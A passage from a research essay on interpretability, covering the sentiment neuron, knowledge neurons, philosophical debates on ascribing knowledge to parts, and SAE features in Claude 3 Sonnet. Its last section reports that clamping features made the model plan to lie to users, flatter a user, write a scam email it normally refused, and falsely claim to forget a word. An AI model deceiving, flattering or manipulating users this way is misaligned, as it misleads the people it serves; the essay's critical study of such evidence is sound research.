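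Donnelly and Roegiest did this with the weights that Radford and colleagues released. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. They used four datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST and MR), Amazon customer reviews (CR) and full-length film reviews (IMDB).

| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
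|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

On IMDB, adding the other units to the sentiment neuron raises the score by 0.82 points, while adding the sentiment neuron to the other units raises it by only 0.51. Radford and colleagues' reasoning would therefore equally support the conclusion that almost all the information is in the other units. IMDB was also the dataset most favourable to their claim, since on the other three the sentiment neuron alone scores about three points below the full set of units.

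Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. When they instead removed units in order of their weight in the full classifier, accuracy stayed above the sentiment neuron's until only about 100 units were left. A few other units rivalled the sentiment neuron on their own.

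The claim that only this unit carries sentiment is therefore false. But Donnelly and Roegiest go too far when they add that the neuron appears to hinder classification on SST. Deleting it gains 0.11 points, or about two of the 1,821 sentences in the standard SST test set. The comparison with random sets also matches one unit against a hundred, and it remains remarkable that the single unit does nearly as well.

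### Changing the unit while the network writes

Donnelly and Roegiest describe their experiment as an ablation, but they removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's inputs. The neuron was still active in the network as it processed each review, and could pass its signal to the other units at every byte. They then trained a new classifier, which could learn to rely on those other units. Their result shows that the classifier can work without the neuron, but not whether the network can.

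Radford and colleagues intervened on the running network by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 for every step while the network generated reviews. The network praised a hammock and some well-fitting trousers when the unit was at 1, and complained of a blank package and a waste of money when it was at −1. OpenAI called the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment. This experiment supports the claim that the sentiment neuron influences the network's predictions, since fixing the disconnected detector in the toy circuits would have had no such effect.

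This evidence is limited because Radford and colleagues printed only a handful of random samples, did not report how often the tone came out as intended, and did not fix any other units for comparison. Some of the negative samples contain praise, and one opens with "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Another possible explanation is that the other units still carried favourable sentiment.

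Holding a unit at one end of its range for a whole review also differs from letting it vary normally. The experiment shows that the output is sensitive to the unit, but not how much the network's ordinary predictions depend on it. One could measure this by holding the unit at its average value while the network reads real reviews and checking how much worse it predicts the next byte. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest report such a test.

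### Sentiment in later language models

Later language models are mostly transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The architecture doesn't favor any individual axis of this stream, so there is less reason to expect a single axis to represent sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that sentiment in the GPT-2 and Pythia models lay along a direction spread over many axes, so the part worth examining was a feature rather than a single unit.

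They also ran a kind of test that no one had run on the sentiment neuron. They selected film reviews that a Pythia model classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction from its activations at every word and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered it by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had stored a summary of the preceding words there.

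In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of three Llama models. The best probes, which were in the middle layers, distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with about 90% accuracy. Some probes were up to 14% more accurate than the same models' answers to a prompt. A model may therefore contain information about sentiment that it does not use when asked, though part of the probes' advantage may come from the labelled examples they were trained on.

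In the preprint *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) averaged a model's activations for short texts about nine emotional categories, one of them neutral, and found the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this direction lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B and by 37.2 points, to chance level, in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions, three per model, lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average. Adding the emotion direction during generation steered only Llama and Mistral models. Steering failed in Qwen models even though removal greatly lowered their accuracy, so a failure to steer is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a direction.

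Random directions are also a weaker control than they appear. Removing a direction removes only the activation's component along it. For a random direction, that component is typically very small, so removing it may do little harm because little is removed. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured how much this matters in two small Qwen2.5 models. They removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions and, for comparison, random spaces of the same dimension. In the smaller model, the emotion space held 4.66% of the activations' energy (their squared length) and the random spaces held 0.77%.

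Removing the whole emotion space lowered the smaller model's accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for a random space. Khan and colleagues then removed only a fraction of the emotion space, so that both removals changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion space still lowered accuracy more than removing a random space, but the difference shrank to 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On film-review sentences, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models, and neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

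This matched test is deliberately mild and leaves much of the emotion space in place, so a small loss doesn't mean that the models hardly use that space. But it shows that the gap between 9.3 and 0.8 came partly from the size of the change rather than its content. Khan and colleagues had also trained probes on the same emotion directions, and the probes classified tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. The researchers note that this does not show that the unmodified models use the information.

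A direction can track sentiment reliably and still leave out most of what changes in a model's activations when the sentiment of a text changes. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) compared models' activations for good and bad outcomes of 221 events, written in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the two outcomes pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. But for a typical pair of texts, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

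Some of the remainder varied with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the part related to tone, blinded judges found that the steered text matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of comparisons. The text kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases. Someone who studied only the shared direction would know whether a text was favourable but miss much of how the model represented it.

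*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that setting the two to four most important neurons in each layer to zero sharply lowered a model's emotion score, and that zeroing up to 128 per layer lowered it only slightly more. The score measures how far the activations lie along an emotion direction, not how emotional the generated text is. This suggests that a few neurons in each layer supply much of the signal, but not that any one of them is a sentiment neuron for the whole model.

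### Whether the network understands sentiment

OpenAI wrote in 2017 that predicting the next character had led its network to discover "the concept of sentiment". This is a claim about the whole network, so the relevant evidence is how the network handles sentiment across a wide range of texts.

That evidence is mixed. The probe on all 4,096 units set a record of 91.8% for sorting SST sentences into favourable and unfavourable. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, it scored 52.9%, just below the best earlier result of 53.6%. OpenAI also reported that the network did worse the less a text resembled a review. Donnelly and Roegiest found that it missed sentiment a reviewer only implied, as in a remark that a film was what you would get by putting Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas in a blender.

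Donnelly and Roegiest also added one word to the end of every test review. With "Wonderful" at the end, accuracy on SST fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what one would get by calling every review favourable. "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. The classifier used only the network's state after the last byte, and Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged the units over the whole text instead, accuracy stayed at about 89% with either word, so the drop was due at least partly to how the experimenters read the network.

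Claims about concepts in current models face a different difficulty. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carry over to new contexts and influence the model's behavior. To capture the concepts and not just the words for them, they told the writer of their example stories not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this precaution with static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. Averages of these vectors also revealed a text's emotion, even when the text did not name it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many words that tend to occur near "desperate". Reading emotions from a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model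 represents more than associations between words.

Negation is a harder test because an average of static vectors ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good". Tigges and colleagues tracked activation along the sentiment direction through the layers of a small GPT-2 model on 27 examples of negation. In a sentence such as "You never fail", the activation at "fail" started negative and became positive after several layers. Between 78% and 100% of the examples flipped, depending on the method used to find the direction. The model was therefore combining words rather than just looking each one up, at least in short sentences with a simple negation.

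## Knowledge neurons and the ascription of knowledge to parts

Researchers were tempted to draw conclusions about a whole network from the sentiment neuron, but with factual knowledge they are tempted to reason from the whole network to its parts. People say that a language model knows the capital of France because it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To infer from this alone that some part of the model knows it is a fallacy of division. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reported that a handful of neurons express each fact, and called them "knowledge neurons". Experiments can help settle whether those neurons store the fact, but whether a neuron is the sort of thing that could know a fact is a philosophical question. Philosophers had argued about it in the case of brains long before there were language models.

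### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word. Each of its 12 layers contains a feed-forward network with 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864. A neuron's incoming weights (its "key") determine which inputs activate it. Its outgoing weights (its "value") are a vector that the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the layer's output. Dai and colleagues treated these keys and values as a memory, as Geva and colleagues had proposed. A prompt about Ireland's capital matches certain keys, and the corresponding values push the output towards "Dublin".

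To find the neurons responsible for an answer, they used a method called integrated gradients. Let P(w) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer when one neuron's activation is w, and let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation on that prompt. The neuron's attribution score is

score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the slope of P, or how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the slope at 20 points.

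Using only the slope at the normal activation could mislead, because a neuron's effect may level off. Suppose w̄ is 4, and the probability climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 as the activation goes from 0 to 2, then stays at 0.7. The slope at 4 is zero, which would suggest that the neuron doesn't matter. But the slope is 0.25 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.125, and the score is 4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

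This is also 0.7 − 0.2, because when only one neuron varies, the integral always equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability would fall if that neuron were set to zero. The score therefore misses whatever single-unit ablation misses. For example, both units in the duplicate-unit circuit would score zero.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then compared about nine wordings of the same fact and kept the neurons that recurred in most of them, to discard neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular phrase. They first required a neuron to recur in 70% of the wordings, then raised or lowered that share until each relation (capital, birthplace and so on) had an average of two to five neurons per fact. This procedure partly determined the overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact, so that average is poor evidence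 that BERT stores facts in so few neurons.

### Suppressing and rewriting the neurons

Dai and colleagues ran the search on 27,738 facts from 34 relations. For comparison, they repeated it, scoring each neuron by its activation, which picks out the neurons most active on a prompt whether or not they affect the answer.

| | Chosen by attribution score | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
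| Shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Probability of correct answer, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Probability of correct answer, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The last two rows give relative changes in probability, not the share of answers that changed. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 60%, a fall of 29.03% leaves it at 43%, which may well still be the highest of any answer. Some fall is expected, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. But the size of the fall is informative, since removing four neurons out of nearly 37,000 lowers the probability by more than a quarter.

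A second experiment tested what activates the neurons. On web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first part. But Dai and colleagues masked the answer in the first group and random words in the second, so the neurons may simply be active whenever BERT is about to produce "Dublin". Individual examples suggest something more specific. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence that calls it the country's capital and largest city, and −0.30 on one about enjoying a "Dublin experience" in the country's "famed city". However, these neurons may have responded to the word "capital", which appears only in the first sentence.

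Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons for each one. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's value and added eight times the new answer's vector. This displaced the old answer in 48.5% of cases and made the new one BERT's top answer in 34.4%. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a success rate of zero. This shows that the chosen neurons are active when BERT produces its answer, so whatever someone writes into their values reaches the output, but it doesn't show that those values contained the old fact. Like the random directions in the sentiment studies, random neurons are a weak control, because many of them may be almost inactive on the prompt.

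Erasing a whole relation worked better for some relations than for others. Setting the values of 20 neurons to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, by 141.2% for places of work and by 10.1% for other relations. For citizenship, the increases were 36.7% and 4.2%.

### Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that if a fact has a location, that is the best place to change it. They used Causal Tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues had introduced to find the layers that carry a fact.

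Causal Tracing takes three runs of the model. In the first, the prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in, and the model answers "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the word vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. In the third, the experimenter keeps the same noise but pastes in the activations from the first run at one word and a few adjacent layers. If the probability recovers to 0.462, those activations have restored half of the lost probability, and the tracing effect at that word and those layers is 0.5.

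Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then edited the facts at various layers with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for replacing a fact by changing one layer's feed-forward weights. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, and the related method MEMIT edits a range of nearby layers, because the tracing effect is largest there on average. But for many individual facts, the effect was largest elsewhere, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

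Editing still worked at almost every layer. On a scale where 1 means the false answer has become certain, edits scored 0.99 on average at layer 6 and above 0.96 at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

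Edits that nearly always succeed may leave little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with several editing methods. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

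They suggest this happens because information builds up over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They do not conclude that tracing is worthless, since it may correctly show which activations carry a fact even if it does not show where an intervention will change the answer.

This weakens one of Dai and colleagues' arguments, because they offered successful manipulation as evidence that they had found the right neurons. Hase and colleagues tested layers, not individual neurons, so they have not shown that the knowledge neurons are in the wrong place. Another reason for doubt is that Dai and colleagues found their neurons mostly in BERT's top layers, while Meng and colleagues located factual recall in the middle layers of GPT models. The models and methods differ, but at least one of these locations cannot be where transformers in general keep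 facts.

### Knowledge or word patterns

Dai and colleagues tried to filter out neurons that respond to grammar. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar and found neurons just as readily. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun. In BERT, the procedure identified the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It identified another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that".

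Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several", so the neuron does seem to carry something general. But the change also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, but it is not a plural word, since "scattered rioting" is grammatical. We would expect this result if the neuron tracked which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

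Suppressing the neurons had little effect on which form BERT chose. In the most affected test, the share of grammatical choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits by Dai's method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME changes the requested answer far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues asked whether its edits count as changes in knowledge. Someone who comes to believe that Rome is the capital of Canada should stop believing that Ottawa is. After ROME made this edit in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when given the start of a sentence about Ottawa, it still called the city the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests on GPT-2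 XL and LLaMA-2, ROME produced the requested answer at least 96% of the time, but it did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Yao and colleagues had found a similar gap: edits carried over to about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of consequences. For example, a model edited to say that a man studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College should also say that he was a student in Boston, not Dublin.

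Niu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which others, and that the rest of the model determines the final output. Their evidence supports this better for edited facts than for facts that a model learned in training. A failed edit shows that changing those weights was not enough to teach the model a new fact. The old fact may survive because several parts of the network carry it, or because later layers compensate for the change. In that case the model could fully know the old fact even though no small group of neurons holds it.

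The experiments also cover only models that are small and old by 2026 standards. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models larger than GPT-J.

### Whether a part can know anything

Even if an experiment did find a neuron that stored a fact, in the sense that nothing else in the network carried it, some philosophers would deny that the neuron knew anything. The neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker make this argument about brains in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), a defence of their earlier book on the foundations of neuroscience. They object to the common practice of writing that the brain, or some region of it, knows, believes or decides.

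Their argument starts from the claim that to know something is to have a complex set of abilities, and that an ability is defined by what it enables its owner to do. An animal that knows where the water is can walk there, lead others to it and look puzzled if the water is gone. Its brain can do none of these things. The animal would lose these abilities without the right neural structures, but that doesn't mean the structures have the abilities, just as an aeroplane's need for engines doesn't mean that the engines fly.

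Bennett and Hacker call the mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. They concede in a note that it isn't strictly a fallacy, though it leads to invalid inferences. In an ordinary fallacy of division, the conclusion makes sense and may be true. The lining of a heavy chair might be heavy too, and one can weigh it to find out. But on their view, "The hippocampus knows the way home" has no clear sense, so no experiment could show it to be true or false. They accept that some words for the whole animal also apply to its parts: a leg can hurt, and a stomach can digest. One has to look at how each word works, much as van Eemeren and Grootendorst recommend for "heavy" and "edible".

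Bennett and Hacker also reject the milder claim that the brain contains encoded information. They argue that a code requires conventions shared by those who write and read it, and that neurons have none. A botanist can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nobody encoded the age there. The same could be said of a fact that a probe reads from a network's activations. Many researchers, however, use "encode" to mean only that the information can be recovered and that something downstream depends on it, which requires no conventions.

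They take a more sweeping position on computers, holding that even a whole computer does not literally remember or calculate, just as a filing cabinet doesn't remember and a slide rule doesn't calculate. On their view, saying that a computer remembers is a mistake, but not a mereological one, because the word doesn't literally apply to the whole either. If they are right, BERT itself does not know that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, so the inference fails at its first step. A modern chatbot is a harder case than a slide rule, because it answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes, as people do when they know something. But even if this behaviour shows that the chatbot knows something, it doesn't show that a neuron inside it does, because the neuron doesn't answer questions.

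The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). In 1969 he had distinguished the *personal* level of explanation, where we explain what people do by what they think and feel, from the *subpersonal* level, where we explain it by the workings of their parts. He therefore agreed that full-blown belief and pain belong to the person. But in passages that Bennett and Hacker quote, he argued that some brain processes are so like guessing or believing that scientists may stretch the words to cover them. A small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor without knowing much about doctors, and a part of the brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, describes how later writers adapted Dennett's distinction to different views of the mind, and Hornsby, in *Personal and Sub-personal*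 (2000), defends the original version, which she thinks much recent work has lost sight of.

Dennett defended this way of speaking as a research method, the *intentional stance*, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and aims. Applied to the brain, the method ascribes progressively simpler psychological attributes to smaller parts, as Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*. This guards against explaining a person's knowledge by positing a smaller knower inside. A subsystem might sort of recall a capital city, but its neurons would only add and multiply. On this approach, the term "knowledge neuron" applies "knowledge" at the wrong level, because a single neuron is simple enough to describe without it.

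Bennett and Hacker answer that we can say the child knows, in a weaker sense, that her father is a doctor because she says so and points to his office. A part of the brain does not even begin to do such things, so it can't know anything even in that weaker sense. They also deny that describing parts of the brain as knowing things explains anything. When surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, saying that one half doesn't know what the other has seen only redescribes the patient's odd behaviour, in their view. They do allow that borrowed vocabulary can be fruitful, as when physicists modelled electricity on the flow of water and obtained a theory they could test.

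This last concession offers a better way to judge the label "knowledge neuron" than a general ban, because the label can be tested. If the neurons held knowledge of a capital city, changing them should also change the answers to reversed questions and to questions about what the fact implies. Niu and colleagues' results with ROME suggest that such tests would fail. The label would then lead people to expect the wrong things, which is a more serious fault than having no testable consequences.

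The philosopher John Searle objected from the opposite side. According to Bennett and Hacker, he holds that consciousness is a property of the brain and occurs there as digestion occurs in the stomach. He argued that this does not confuse part and whole, because the brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person. He also feared that their view would forbid scientists to ask how the brain causes conscious experience. *Do Brains Think?* attributes part of the disagreement to Searle's wanting an account of what is causally sufficient for consciousness, while Bennett and Hacker discuss what is causally necessary.

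They reply that a brain is part of a human being, whether or not it is part of a person, and that research into the causes of vision can continue as before. On digestion, they say that someone who opens a stomach can see food being digested, while someone who opens a skull sees only what happens in the brain while its owner is thinking. This reply will not persuade a reader who believes that thinking is one of those brain processes. In any case, Searle's view gives little support to knowledge neurons, because he ascribes consciousness to the whole brain, which is far larger than a group of four neurons.

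### Testing the neurons as beliefs

On another view, a part can hold a representation while the belief belongs to the whole. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside language models for a tag that marks sentences as true or false, and say that finding one would justify attributing beliefs to the model. They reject the objection that a model cannot have beliefs because its training only rewards predicting words. They point out that evolution selected only for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce.

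They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They do not discuss knowledge neurons, which differ from the representations they have in mind because a knowledge neuron is associated with one fact and cannot be used to evaluate arbitrary sentences. Their conditions are still a useful test of Dai and colleagues' findings.

*Accuracy* requires that the representation be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Dai and colleagues start their search from the correct answer, so each set of neurons is matched to a truth by design. They do not report whether the neurons for Dublin would stay inactive when the model is given the statement that Cork is the capital of Ireland. Such checks matter. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to the test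 set for another team's truth probes, and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

*Coherence* requires the representation to be logically consistent and to treat sentences with the same meaning alike. Knowledge neurons meet this requirement for simple rewordings, but only because the procedure discards neurons that don't recur across them. Negations and combinations of facts remain untested. The failures with reversed statements and synonyms count against ROME's edits, but are only indirect evidence about the neurons that Dai's method selects.

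The neurons do poorly on *uniformity*, which requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects, so that researchers can find out what the model believes about new ones. Two facts from different relations share 0.09 neurons on average. Dai and colleagues present this as a success because it lets them alter one fact without disturbing others, but it also means that researchers can't use the neurons for Irish geography to find out what BERT believes about footballers' birthplaces. The attribution method works for any subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a good theory of where to look could make up for scattered representations. But researchers must supply the answer before the method can find the neurons, so it cannot reveal a belief they don't already suspect.

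The neurons come closest to meeting the condition of *use*, which requires that the model rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Suppressing them lowers the probability of the right answer, but a belief affects more than the answer to one question. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. A model that had been using this representation as a belief should then stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. The equivalent test for BERT would be to suppress the neurons for Dublin and pose a problem that requires knowing Ireland's capital but doesn't ask for it. Dai and colleagues tested only fill-in-the-blank questions, and they leave open whether a transformer can use its stored facts for reasoning.

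## Deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The search for knowledge neurons starts from a known answer, whereas an SAE produces millions of features whose meanings researchers then have to work out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model that their employer, Anthropic, had released that March. They labelled some of the features "treacherous turns", "secrecy or discreetness" and "self-improving AI". The researchers warned against concluding from such features that the model schemes against its users, and several of their experiments show why.

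### Finding and labelling the features

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three SAEs on them, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Let x be the list of activations at one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE calculates how active each feature is, then adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

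x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the pattern that detects feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and b and the bᵢ are constants. Training penalises both the squared distance between x̂ and x and the total activation of the features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the features.

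Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the researchers searched for the ones they wanted. They ran prompts on a topic through the model, noted which features activated, and often discarded those that also activated on contrasting prompts. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good. A search like this can show that the model has features related to deception, but not that deception plays a large part in what the model does.

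The passages behind the labels came from public collections of web text.

| Label | Subjects of some of the top passages |
|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | covert operations, a donation under a pseudonym, secret court orders |
| Treacherous turns | a company buyer's bait and switch, websites that add advertising once they dominate, a prosecutor who breaks a promise |
| Biding time, hiding strength | characters waiting years for revenge, an army too weak to fight |
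| Influence and manipulation | keeping a boss's attention, reaching a man's heart through his stomach |
| Self-improving AI | debates about machines that improve themselves |

Most of these passages are film dialogue or forum posts, and only the last group is about AI. "Treacherous turn" is an AI safety term for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. In an appendix, the researchers describe the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits the passages just as well and sounds much less like a finding about the model.

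The text used to train the SAEs contained no conversations between a human and an assistant in Claude's usual format. The passages that activate a feature most strongly therefore cannot show whether it is active when the model itself deceives someone.

Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of four features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 passages for each. Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones matched less well. *Sensitivity*, or how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label, was harder to measure. The researchers also found that the SAEs lacked features for some of the information in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

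The size of the SAE also affects how it divides concepts into features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues warn that some results might change if an SAE grouped concepts related to dishonesty differently, although they had seen no evidence of this.

### Turning the features up

To test whether the features affect what the model writes, the researchers *clamped* them, which means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value c. They did this at every token, including the user's question, and left the rest of the activations unchanged:

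x_new = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

They stated c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data. If this maximum is 10 and the current text doesn't activate the feature, clamping the feature to five times its maximum adds 50 units of its direction at every token.

With the secrecy feature set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret in its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering. Setting the "sycophantic praise" feature to the same level made the model call a user an unmatched genius for claiming to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Setting "scam emails" to ten times its maximum made it write an urgent request for $1,000,000 in response to a prompt it normally refused.

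These results are good evidence that the labels describe something about how the network uses the features. The researchers labelled each feature from texts that activated it, and when they clamped it in contexts where it had been inactive, the output still fitted the label. They also tried to steer the model without the SAE, using directions calculated from a few contrasting examples. In five of seven cases, including secrecy, only the SAE features steered the model usefully. They chose the seven cases because feature steering had already worked in them, so the comparison favours the features.

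The researchers also tried to make the model more truthful. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget on request. Just before this reply, a feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude's reply included the word and said that it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

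The top passages for the first feature include one about a man in a "terrible quandary" and another about someone torn over an arbitration clause, so its activity here need not mean that the model was struggling with its conscience. The feature was active when the model gave the false answer, and making it more active produced the true one, but this doesn't settle what the feature does at its ordinary level. Setting it to zero would have tested more directly whether it affected the original reply.

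The untruth is also unusual. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a commentary on the study, Mowshowitz (2024) at first found it strange to treat the reply as something to correct, since the user had asked for it. He came to agree that it was dishonest, but in the sense of playing along with a social fiction, which is quite different from the treacherous turns in the feature list.

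### Capacity and tendency

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world. The top passages are evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet represents deception, which is part of knowing about it. The secrecy experiment shows that the model can produce a deceptive plan when someone alters its activations. Neither result shows how often the unaltered model deceives people, so neither supports the claim that the model is deceptive.

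When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This doesn't show that the ordinary model tends to believe it is a bridge, and the evidence from the secrecy feature has the same form. When they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers write that this doesn't mean the model would say racist things in normal operation, and that clamping may force it to do what it was trained to resist.

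Steering a feature to five times its maximum can produce an effect that doesn't occur at any normal activation. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(f − 20), where f is the secrecy feature's activation, and f never exceeds 10 on real text. The neuron then outputs 0 on every real input. If a researcher clamps f to 50, the neuron outputs 30, which may change the model's answer completely. The connection is real, but it has no effect on real text. A trained network has many other routes from a feature to the output, and some may work at ordinary activations, but a researcher who steers far above the normal range can't tell those routes from one like this.

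Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to clamp features to values outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active along with several related ones, and they were changing only one. If so, a large clamp may partly make up for the missing features, and the same behaviour might occur at lower values when all of them are active. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but they did not test it. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, for example repeating one token indefinitely.

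Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects more systematically on the same model, using 29 features related to social bias and political views. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test changed little for steering factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. If these factors are on the same scale as the earlier clamps, the secrecy experiment was at the edge of the range, and the scam email and the racist abuse were outside it. But a model can answer general-knowledge questions correctly while in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Anthropic suggests that steering may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective.

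The same experiments showed that a feature's effects can differ from what its label suggests, even within the range that preserved accuracy. Increasing a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic explains that it identified the features by the contexts that activate them, and that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effects to match those contexts.

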